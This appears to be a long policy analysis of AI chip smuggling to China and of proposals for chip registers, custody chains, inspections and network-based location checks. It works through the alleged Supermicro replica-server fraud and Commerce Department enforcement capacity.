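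It remains unclear what the government told NVIDIA, and when. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The letters should be better evidence than Huang's memory. In a separate interview with House investigators, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Counting phrases in a transcript of more than 250 pages is a crude method, and in some cases he no doubt really didn't know or remember.

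### How many chips have gone?

McGuire (2026) notes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators pressed Huang on how many chips had reached China. The hearing did not settle the number. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The top of that range is at least twenty times the bottom. For comparison, Tang and Tran cite researchers who think the H200 policy would let Chinese buyers lawfully purchase just under a million H200s.

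Adding up known cases gives a minimum number of smuggled chips. If the Keelung allegations are true and the servers had eight GPUs each, that case adds 592 chips. The Malaysian seizures add none, because the servers didn't arrive. This method is unlikely to overcount, but it misses any smuggling that went undetected.

Seizures can also support a guess at the total number of servers smuggled, but the guess depends almost entirely on the share that customs is assumed to catch, which nobody knows. For the 102 servers seized in Malaysia, a catch rate of one in ten would mean that another 918 got through, carrying about 7,300 GPUs. A rate of one in a hundred would mean that about 10,100 got through, carrying roughly 81,000 GPUs.

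A storekeeper would take the number of chips sold to each country, subtract recorded re-exports and write-offs, and compare the balance with a count of the chips there. NVIDIA and the server makers have much of the sales data, although servers don't always go to the invoice address. The count is missing. Even with one, the difference would include spares in cupboards and servers still in their crates, so a six-month delay in building a data centre could look much like smuggling.

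## What registers and custody chains have been proposed for AI chips?

Since 2023, researchers have published at least seven designs for a register of AI chips. All would record who holds the chips, and most would send auditors or inspectors to check. Their rules resemble those of arsenals and military storekeeping, but none of the designs appears to be modelled on either. The researchers drew mostly on nuclear arms control.

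### Uranium, warships and ghost guns

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for checking whether companies and governments follow rules on training large AI models. Its main precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, likens a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy. Of the proposals, this is the closest to a stores ledger, because nuclear inspectors also compare a book balance with a physical inventory. Chips are easier to account for because they can be counted individually, like rifles, whereas much nuclear material is powder or liquid that must be weighed, which makes small discrepancies unavoidable.

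In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted online in 2025), Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each type of dual-use equipment that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But this comparison covers only manufacturing, and reselling servers requires little more than a warehouse and a bank account.

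In a footnote to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare "ghost chips", which a factory would make secretly and never register, with ghost guns, which people make privately without serial numbers. They think ghost chips are unlikely because advanced chips are hard to manufacture. In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng (2024) cites American rules requiring companies to report transfers of military equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions systems for tracing medicines, court evidence, satellites and minerals from conflict zones.

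*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the closest precedents to arsenal tracking. It contains a draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would halt the development of AI much smarter than humans until it can proceed safely. One precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties gave each other inventories of their largest warships and promised to report replacements. Another is a 1987 missile treaty that allowed inspectors to watch factory gates, and to weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile.

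These treaties are good evidence that rival governments will sometimes declare what they have and let inspectors in, but weaker evidence of how accurate the declarations would be. The American audits of rifles and missiles are more direct evidence of accuracy, and the chip proposals don't seem to use them.

### Who reports, and when

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the simplest design. Owners and data-centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and every sale would require an update. The paper estimates that a regulator could set this up in less than a year. Other designs start tracking chips at the factory or require governments to do the reporting.

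| Proposal | Who reports | What triggers an entry | Who checks | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Factories, then each holder | Delivery to the final owner, resale, damage | A group of governments, by random inspection | Some may never be found |
| Sastry and colleagues | Makers, sellers, resellers | Each transfer | Auditors of the ledger | Outside the register, which covers new chips |
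| Cheng | Chip vendors, then later holders | Manufacture, each transfer | US Commerce Department (BIS) | Perhaps on resale |
| Belfield | Makers, sellers, resellers | Each transfer | Random audits, from factory to data centre | Perhaps through separate data-centre reports |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Factories, then each holder | Manufacture, change of owner, move across a border | National or international inspectors, certified auditors | Surprise inspections |
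| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Owners and data-centre operators | First registration, each sale | Central regulator | Owners declare them |
| Scher and colleagues | Governments | First declaration, 90-day updates, planned transfers | International body, with the US and China also checking | Declarations, sales records, inspections |

A register that records only transfers can track chips between honest firms, but it misses thefts because thieves don't report them. A register based on declarations is more like a stocktake, but the holder does the counting. Scher and colleagues propose combining the two. Each government would list its chips with their locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update the list at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval, and inspectors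 could watch the move.

Belfield thinks a register could start with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would be cheap, but the list leaves out specialist server makers and distributors. In the Keelung smuggling case, a six-company register might have shown only that NVIDIA sold the chips to a server maker. Belfield also wants sellers and resellers to report, and judging by the smuggling cases so far, their reports would be the most useful.

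Cheng also expects chips to be easy to register at manufacture. NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market in 2024, so American officials could cover nearly all new chips by dealing with two or three companies. Sales between two foreign firms are harder to track, because the United States had no precedent for making such firms report them. Cheng suggests expanding the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Firms that refused to report could lose access to future chips. Cheng expects American allies to object.

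CNAS (2025) is more optimistic, and says BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. The November 2026 rule gives this view some support because it already covers sales between two Malaysian firms, but it applies to only five countries and so falls far short of a global register.

Officials also need enough staff to process the reports. *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, says BIS has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million. ChinaTalk's *How to enforce the chip ban* notes that companies sell millions of controlled chips a year, too many for officials to follow by hand, and proposes about 5,000 random inspections a year instead.

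Computers could match most entries in a register, but people would have to look into the rest. Suppose firms report six million transfers a year and one in a thousand fails to match. BIS would have to investigate 6,000 discrepancies, more than ten per employee, and those employees also have hundreds of other technologies to control. Registering whole servers instead of chips would reduce the workload, but a swapped tray would then not show up in the register.

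Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* objects that location tracking would burden law-abiding companies while smugglers found ways around it. This objection is weaker against a register, because makers and distributors already keep many of the necessary records for billing, and a register can be useful even if smugglers give false information. If an honest seller reports a sale, the register will at least show which front company bought the servers.

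Limiting who must register chips would make the privacy risks more manageable. Sastry and colleagues worry that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a register, and suggest limiting it to large operators. They also note that governments already track many private transactions. American businesses, for example, must report cash payments of more than $10,000. Few individuals would have to register under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which covers only groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

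Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the register would show how much computing power each AI company has. It would carry the same risks that Sastry and colleagues warn about if a regulator collected companies' reports on their computing use. Spies would want to steal the records, and employees could take what they knew to a competitor.

An attacker could use a register of chip locations to choose targets. Scher and colleagues want most AI chips in declared facilities partly because such chips are easier to "surveil and disable if necessary". Governments that fear this could be done to their own chips may not want to disclose where they are. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons dealt with a similar problem by keeping the exchanged coordinates classified, but that doesn't help a government that is worried about the country receiving them.

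### Counting chips at the factory

A register can be used to detect a missing chip only if the chip was entered in it, so Shavit would begin by counting chips at production. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features small enough for efficient AI training, and inspectors could monitor key machines there by continuous video. Packaging plants are more dispersed, so each batch of wafers would need secure transport and a recorded custodian at every step. When a finished chip reached its final owner, its unique number would be entered in a directory under that owner's name.

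With an independent production figure, the directory has to add up:

*chips produced − chips destroyed = chips with a recorded holder*

Here "produced" includes only chips that have reached their final owner, since those still on the way are in the factories' and carriers' records. A maker that secretly sold 1,000 chips could leave them out of its sales reports, but it would also have to keep them out of the production count. Sastry and colleagues also suggest checking for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials. They leave open how best to put a physical identifier on each chip. One of their ideas is to use tiny manufacturing variations as a fingerprint, which would be harder to copy than a printed number.

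*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests keeping the register on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. This would stop a corrupt official from quietly deleting a sale, but a distributor could still enter a false one. The duplicate books at the Tower had the same weakness. The paper warns that custody chains could become merely symbolic without regular, credible checks.

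### The last recorded holder answers

Belfield, citing Cheng, proposes holding the latest holder in the custody chain responsible if a chip is diverted. Shavit had already proposed this in 2023 for wafers and unfinished chips that go missing between factories. Much the same rule applies to a soldier who signs for a musket. It lets investigators hold someone responsible without first proving who stole the chip.

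Belfield expects the rule to give every company in the chain a strong incentive to prevent diversion. The rule does give companies a reason to guard their stock and get a signature for everything they sell, but it gives them less reason to check who is signing, because the buyer becomes responsible for the chips once it signs. A distributor who suspects that a customer is a shell company might still make the sale if the paperwork is complete. By the time anyone looks for the servers, that customer may have only an empty office and no money to pay a fine.

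One remedy would be to keep the seller partly liable until someone has counted the servers at the buyer's site. That would make sellers more careful, but they might also refuse to deal with small or unfamiliar customers, most of whom are honest.

Liability also depends on being able to punish the holder. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that BIS has almost no leverage over chips once they are in China. A supplier can still refuse further sales, which Belfield thinks is a serious threat because chips go out of date quickly and companies need to keep buying new ones. Being cut off would hurt a cloud company with ten years of expansion plans but would barely affect a firm set up to place a single order.

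Holders could also try to escape responsibility by claiming that chips had broken. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors had overseen their destruction and issued a certificate. Nobody could sell the parts without permission. These rules are stricter than the Pentagon's rules for its own surplus electronics. They would also inconvenience repair shops, since a data centre that replaced a failed chip would have to keep the old one until inspectors came to oversee its destruction.

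### Fifteen missing servers

Suppose a maker records 1,000 servers issued to a distributor. The distributor records 1,000 received and 990 issued to a data centre, which records 985 received. The register now has this:

| Custodian | Received | Issued | Should still hold | Issued but not signed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | – | 1,000 | – | 0 |
| Distributor | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 5 |
| Data centre | 985 | 0 | 985 | – |

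The maker's issues match the distributor's receipts, so the 15 servers that have not reached the data centre did reach the distributor. According to the books, ten of them should still be in the distributor's warehouse. They may be unsold stock, which can be checked by counting them. The distributor says it sent the other five, but the data centre hasn't signed for them.

The distributor answers for all 15, because it was the last to sign for them. If a freight forwarder signed for all 990 servers on collection, the forwarder would answer for the five instead, so forwarders are worth including in the register. Custody must pass when the receiver signs. If it passed when the sender recorded an issue, a distributor could steal five servers, record them as issued, and make the data centre answerable for them.

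If the entries include serial numbers, the register also shows which five servers are unaccounted for. If one of them turns up in a repair shop abroad, investigators will know whose custody it disappeared from. The five might just be on a ship, so the register needs a time limit, perhaps 30 days, after which an issue with no matching receipt prompts an inquiry. Without a limit, missing servers could stay listed as in transit indefinitely.

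Comparing two records can expose a lie only if the people who keep them haven't agreed on it beforehand. If the distributor sells the five servers to a smuggler and bribes a manager at the data centre to sign for all 990, the distributor's 990 issues will match the data centre's 990 receipts, and the register will show no discrepancy. The Storekeeper and the merchant in the gunpowder example colluded in the same way.

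The data centre is now answerable for five servers it never received. A count there would find 985 instead of 990, unless the manager had already covered the gap with a false write-off or sale. A third record might also expose the fraud. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that inspectors compare the register with factory logs, customs and shipping documents, and cloud companies' purchase data. A shipping document that merely copies the distributor's figure would not reveal the shortfall, but if the carrier had independently counted 985 servers on delivery, the conspirators would need to bribe the carrier too.

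Smugglers can set up the buyer themselves, as in the reported case of the Malaysian shell company, and so avoid having to bribe anyone. The register would then be accurate until they shipped the chips on without reporting it.

### Chips sold before the register began

A ledger needs an opening count, and most of these registers would begin without a reliable one. Shavit wrote in 2023 that makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might not be able to locate all of them. Shavit's proposal mostly relies on old chips mattering less as new ones get faster. In the meantime, anyone with enough untracked chips could train a model without inspectors noticing, so the system could only be expected to detect training runs above a certain size. The stock of untracked chips has probably grown since then. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have taken between 100,000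 and one million H100s to China.

Asking owners to declare their chips is quicker. Large cloud companies would probably comply, since they have a lot to lose and their data centres are hard to hide, but smugglers have strong reasons not to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore also suggests registering buildings, including those that could hold AI chips but don't. One possible threshold is power use above one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. The register could include tens of thousands of data centres, but it would give inspectors places to look beyond those that chip owners declare.

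Scher and colleagues propose checking declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. If a company bought 500 servers and declared 300, it would have to account for the other 200. Sales records are probably the best basis for an opening stock, because sellers wrote them before anyone had a reason to hide chips from a register. But they trace chips only to the last recorded buyer, and some buyers had other reasons to lie.

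To find the rest, governments could examine satellite images and electricity use, interview technicians, reward whistleblowers and pay owners to bring in their chips. Scher and colleagues propose buying broken chips too, so that nobody can repair them and use them in secret. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The Keelung case allegedly involved about 600 chips, and whoever received them could have split them between several buildings.

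The treaty's timetable reflects this difficulty inconsistently. Its main text gives governments 120 days to find and register every group of chips above the 16-H100 threshold. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the threshold, and a third in the same building would exceed it. But the expected inspection time in an appendix is 100 days for groups of more than 100 H100s and up to two years for smaller ones. Two years seems more realistic, provided governments want to find the chips.

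A government that wanted to keep a secret stock of chips could tell its own police not to look. Scher and colleagues recognise this and rely on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections, in which other countries can demand to see a suspected site. These methods might uncover a large hidden data centre, but probably not a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building.

Even a willing government can take years to establish an initial inventory. The Pentagon spent at least two years correcting its baseline inventory of handheld missiles, although it owned them and knew which buildings they were supposed to be in.

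## What happens when inspectors count AI servers?

An inspector who visits a warehouse with 2,000 servers will rarely have time to check every one, but a random sample can reveal, with known odds, whether many are missing. Those odds hold only if the inspector can tell a working server from a dummy with the right label. Prosecutors in New York allege that in August 2025 auditors from the server maker Supermicro accepted dummies as real servers.

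### How many servers to check

Suppose a ledger lists N servers, of which D are missing. An inspector picks n serial numbers at random and asks to see those servers. The chance of finding at least one gap is:

*1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n)*

Here C(a, b) means the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that include no missing servers. If a store's records list ten servers and two are missing, an inspector who checks three could draw 120 different samples, 56 of which contain only servers that are present. The inspector therefore has a 53 percent chance of finding that at least one server is missing.

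The table applies the formula to 2,000 servers.

| Servers missing | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 58 |
| 72 | 81 |
| 20 | 277 |
| 1 | 1,900 |

Seventy-two servers with eight GPUs each hold 576 chips, just over the roughly 570 needed to reach the licensing threshold in the November rule. An inspector needs 81 checks to detect a loss of that size, perhaps a day's work if they only read labels. Detecting that a single server is missing takes nearly a full stocktake.

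The size of the store makes little difference to how many servers an inspector needs to check. If 5 percent of 20,000 servers were missing, 59 checks would be enough, only one more than for 2,000. But 5 percent of 20,000 is 1,000 servers, so an inspector who uses the same sample size everywhere will overlook much larger losses at large sites.

If all 58 sampled servers are present, a shortage of 100 is unlikely, but a shortage of 20 is still quite possible, because 58 checks would reveal it only about 45 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that the inspector chooses the servers, so the odds in the table don't apply if the warehouse manager suggests which aisle to start with.

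### When something else is in the box

So far, every missing server has left an empty space. If someone has put a replica there, the inspector also has to recognise it. Call the chance of recognising a replica q. The chance of catching at least one replica in n checks is then roughly:

*1 − (1 − q × D/N)ⁿ*

With 100 replicas among 2,000 servers, the results are as follows.

| q | Chance of catching a replica in 58 checks | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
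|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 58 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 117 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 590 |
| 0.01 | 3% | Out of reach: checking all 2,000 gives 63% |
| 0 | 0% | Out of reach |

When q is zero, a complete count is as useless as a small sample. An inspector who reads labels will record 2,000 servers whether there are 100 replicas or 2,000. (The Pentagon ran the same risk when it counted missile containers without opening them.)

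Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula treats each replica as an independent chance to detect the fraud. The replicas probably come from one workshop and look alike, so an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. If there is a 10 percent chance that the inspector's method detects every replica of this kind, and a 90 percent chance that it detects none, 58 checks would expose the fraud 9.5 percent of the time. Checking every server would raise that only to 10 percent. Checking a few servers with a different method would be better.

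### The audits of Supermicro's customer

*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Department of Justice press release from March 2026, sets out the charges against three people linked to Supermicro: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that they used a company in Southeast Asia as a front for buyers in China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

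In the press release, $2.5 billion is the value of the sales, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled servers. The release gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

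As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with the customer's executives to manage the auditors' access and helped produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

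The defendants also allegedly influenced who did the counting. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that when Supermicro began an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from within the company to do it. The US armed forces bar armorers from doing the monthly weapons count, but this rule would achieve little if the armorers could choose who did it instead.

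A stricter audit followed in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants had filled the customer's warehouses with non-working replicas. The Department of Justice says there were thousands of replicas, while Gerut writes of hundreds. Sun allegedly estimated that the job would need about 100 people. Their labour would have cost very little compared with the value of the servers.

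The audit recorded 2,107 servers in three warehouses. One auditor allegedly spent the inspection elsewhere, entertained at the customer's expense. Sun sent this auditor photos and videos of the staged servers, according to the indictment as reported by KEYT, a California television station. When Sun told Liaw how the audit had gone, Liaw allegedly replied "That's spectacular!" and began placing new orders within days.

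q was presumably close to zero for the absent auditor, since even a crude replica can look right in a photo. If 1,000 of the 2,107 servers were replicas, an auditor who opened and properly tested five at random would have had a 96 percent chance of exposing the fraud.

The auditors could also have asked where the other servers were. The alleged Thai order of October 2023 works out to roughly $227,000 per server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers, and at twice that price about 5,500. The comparison is rough because some of the orders came after the audit, but the 2,107 servers were probably well under half of the customer's total purchases. The total is useful only when compared with a book balance for the same day, which the Department of Justice doesn't give.

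The large number still in storage should also have seemed odd. A company that buys AI chips for its own use normally wants them running before they go out of date. A delay can have an innocent cause, such as a late power connection, but an auditor could have asked to see the building site.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer to make its own post-shipment check. According to EconoTimes, the indictment cites a recording from 18 December, the day before the visit, of Sun and others changing serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say some of the replicas from August were about to be displayed again. The officer allegedly faced these replicas during the visit, and Sun is also alleged to have posed as someone from the customer's law firm and answered the officer's questions. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say what the officer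 concluded, so it would be unfair to count the visit as a second failure.

### What the defendants and the company say

Sun pleaded guilty in a Manhattan federal court on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, says the four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. Under the plea deal, prosecutors can call on Sun for information and testimony. Sentencing is due on 8 September 2027.

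Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw still denied the charges after Sun's plea and that Chang had not appeared in court. Prosecutors say Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027, according to EconoTimes, although in August the trial was set for March.

Sun's plea makes the general story of the diversion much more credible, but it is weaker evidence of what Liaw and Chang knew. A witness awaiting sentencing also has a reason to help the prosecution. Liaw and Chang are presumed innocent.

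Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders in March that the conduct had broken company policy and that the company had been deceived. The prosecutors' account partly supports this, because they say Supermicro's compliance team was one of the targets of the deception. The company has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

In August, Supermicro's board announced that an independent investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged smuggling scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned buyers. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that the company gave few details. The announcement didn't mention the four Supermicro employees whom authorities in Taiwan had detained in July for questioning about sales to a technology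 company.

A small review can also produce a misleadingly clean result. In 2024 an earlier internal investigation reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion or attempts to evade export controls, although the alleged scheme was already under way according to the dates in the court records. If one transaction in 20 had been suspect, a random sample of 11 would have had only a 43 percent chance of including at least one, and the reviewers would still have had to detect the false paperwork.

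### A check that a replica would fail

An inspector can raise q in stages. Weighing a box, or opening it and lifting the server's lid, will expose an empty case but may miss a real server whose GPUs someone has replaced with broken or older ones. To rule that out, the inspector has to turn the server on and test the chips to confirm what they are.

The private key in each recent NVIDIA data-centre GPU makes such a test possible. A reasonable procedure would be:

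1. Before the visit, the inspector gets a list from NVIDIA and the server maker of which GPUs went into which server.
2. At the site, the inspector picks a server at random, watches staff unpack it, and connects it to power and to the inspector's own computer, with no link to any other network.
3. The inspector's software sends each GPU a new random number to sign, and checks the signature.
4. The inspector compares the identities of the GPUs with the list.

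The random number has to be new each time, or a dishonest holder could record a genuine answer and replay it. The network has to be off, or a genuine GPU in another country could answer for the one in the box. The inspector's own software matters because the holder's software can be made to display any serial number.

If nobody has extracted a key from one of the chips, q for this test should be close to 1. A replica has no key to sign with. A different genuine GPU would produce a valid signature, but its identity would not be on that server's list. A GPU installed during an honest repair would also be missing from the list if nobody had updated it.

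The main cost is time. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a team of two needs two hours to unpack, connect, test and repack one server. For eight-hour days, the totals are:

| Servers tested | Team hours | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Just over 1 |
| 58 | 116 | About 15 |
| 277 | 554 | About 69 |
| 2,107 | 4,214 | About 527 |

Inspectors could feasibly run five tests, which would be enough to expose fraud on the scale that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. Authenticating every server in those warehouses would take one team more than two years. Small substitutions are harder to detect. Finding 20 replicas among 2,000 servers takes 277 tests, however good each test is, so a holder who replaces only a few servers has a fair chance of getting away with it.

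Some equipment can't be tested in a warehouse. An eight-GPU server needs about 8 kilowatts at full load, more than an ordinary wall socket can supply, although starting it up takes less. A rack such as the GB300 NVL72 needs liquid cooling, so an inspector would have to wait until it is installed to test it.

Servers already running in a data centre are easier to count. Software could query all their GPUs over the building's own network, perhaps within an hour. The inspector would then have to confirm that the responses came from the machines in the room, for example by switching off a randomly chosen server and checking that the right GPUs stopped responding. Operators may object because switching off a server could interrupt a customer's work, and because an official's software would run on machines that hold customers' data. A remote location check would avoid the visit, but it has other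 problems.

Honest holders will sometimes fail the test too. If one genuine server in 100 won't start during an inspection, an inspector who tests 58 has a 44 percent chance of finding at least one of these. Treating every failure as fraud would make the test unusable. A better rule would be to seal the faulty server, test another, and return once the holder has repaired the first.

Unannounced inspections would also help, but American officials can't just walk into a warehouse in another country. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examines checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the usual procedure. Specialists in Washington choose a shipment and notify the foreign government, the company or both, and officers then schedule the visit through the embassy. A dishonest holder can use that time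 to prepare. Powering on the servers is a good defence, because a holder with a few weeks' notice can print labels but can't make a working GPU. The holder could still borrow genuine servers for the day, so the inspector needs the list of identities.

### How many visits the Commerce Department can make

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year to September 2025, 54 before shipment and 1,786 after, according to its annual report. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to chemicals, and the report doesn't give a figure for AI servers. The 5,000 random chip inspections a year that ChinaTalk proposed would be nearly three times the total number of post-shipment checks BIS made that year.

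Officers posted at American embassies and consulates made roughly 1,620 of the checks, or about 88 percent. The year before, they made over 1,400, according to a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, an unofficial site.

BIS had 12 of these officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), and wanted 30. If 12 officers did all 1,620 checks, each did about 135, which leaves less than two working days per check for travel, the visit and the report. Testing five servers would take most of that time. An officer who ran the test at every site could visit far fewer sites, so it makes sense to save it for large stocks of AI servers.

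Staffing has since improved. An article on Mondaq, which publishes work by law firms, puts the number of officers abroad at 25 and says the fiscal 2027 budget request asks for more than 65. At 135 checks each, 25 officers could make about 3,400 a year and 65 could make about 8,800. New officers will take time to reach that pace, though, and BIS might do better to limit visits and make each one more thorough.

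Few of the checks take place in China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) lists 174 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, against nearly 1.8 million exports. That is about 0.01 percent, though the auditors describe it as less than 1 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to BIS, since the 1.8 million appears to include goods that need no licence, and BIS tries to pick risky shipments instead of sampling at random.

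It isn't clear how well BIS chooses which shipments to check. The Russia and Belarus audit found that the specialists who chose them used different methods. One searched records from the past 12 months, and another went back as far as five years. Most didn't know about or use the official guide to setting priorities, and none carried out a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and didn't record why they chose one shipment over another. Unlike in a random sample, the odds of a shipment being chosen are unknown, and without a record of the reasons, nobody can check later whether the specialists chose well.

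After a visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the goods are there and in proper use, "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check. Of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The 80 percent favourable rate is encouraging if the officers could tell genuine goods from replicas, since a convincing replica would also be rated favourable.

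BIS also lost track of some checks after approving them. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024 it selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment checks, and the auditors found 99 that were still open months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of those. The other 76 had mostly taken place, but nobody had finished the paperwork, and half had been open for more than a year. A supervisor partly blamed the case-tracking software, which can't send reminders, so staff have to look through the checks one by one.

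Because of the unfinished paperwork, in 13 cases with an unfavourable or unverified result BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its internal watch list, which subjects their future purchases to closer scrutiny, and in five cases it had not opened the preliminary investigation that its rules required. BIS acted on the 13 cases only after the auditors raised them.

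## Can a chip's own location report replace the stocktake?

BIS has too few officers to visit most of the places that hold exported AI chips, so researchers have proposed that chips confirm their own location over the internet. NVIDIA now requires some customers to run software that does something similar. A chip running in the right country can show its approximate location in a fraction of a second, but a chip packed in a crate can't do this because it is switched off.

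### Timing the reply

The method, delay-based location verification, relies on servers at known places, called landmarks. One check has three steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so:

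*greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, that rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is nearly 2,000 km away. The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, because cables bend, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

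*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that combining several landmarks narrows the area where a chip could be. If the same chip answers a landmark in Bangkok, about 1,430 km from Singapore, in 6 milliseconds, it must be within 600 km of Bangkok as well as within 1,000 km of Singapore. The two circles overlap in a lens about 170 km wide and 690 km long, covering part of southern Thailand and the sea beside it.

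A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a quick one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a dishonest host can always add delay but can't make a signal arrive faster than its true travel time. A quick reply to a landmark in Singapore therefore shows that the chip is near Singapore, while a slow reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from a nearby chip on a congested network.

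Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that smugglers could also use private fibre lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. This works only if the inspector has assumed too low a speed. Suppose ordinary internet traffic averages 100 km per millisecond, and the inspector uses that figure to get a tighter estimate. A 10-millisecond round trip would then seem to place the chip within 500 km, but over a direct line it could be 1,000 km away. Radio links are faster still, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km. Anyone who takes over a landmark can also falsify the times.

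A cautious limit on reply times would cause few problems in Singapore, but it would wrongly fail many chips in Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on the Taiwanese side would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the mainland. Ordinary network delays can take that long.

### Chips that don't answer

| Situation | What the landmark receives |
|---|---|
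| Chip running and online at its declared site | A quick, signed reply |
| Chip running and online in China | A slow, signed reply, or none if the owner blocks it |
| Chip in a crate or switched off | Nothing |
| Chip on a network cut off from the internet | Nothing |
| Chip at its declared site, rented to an undeclared tenant | A quick, signed reply |

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method can't detect diversion in transit, because chips can't respond until someone installs and connects them. In the alleged Supermicro fraud, neither the replicas nor genuine servers still in their boxes would have responded. The lack of a response would have been suspicious only if there had been a deadline for the first reply, after which somebody would visit.

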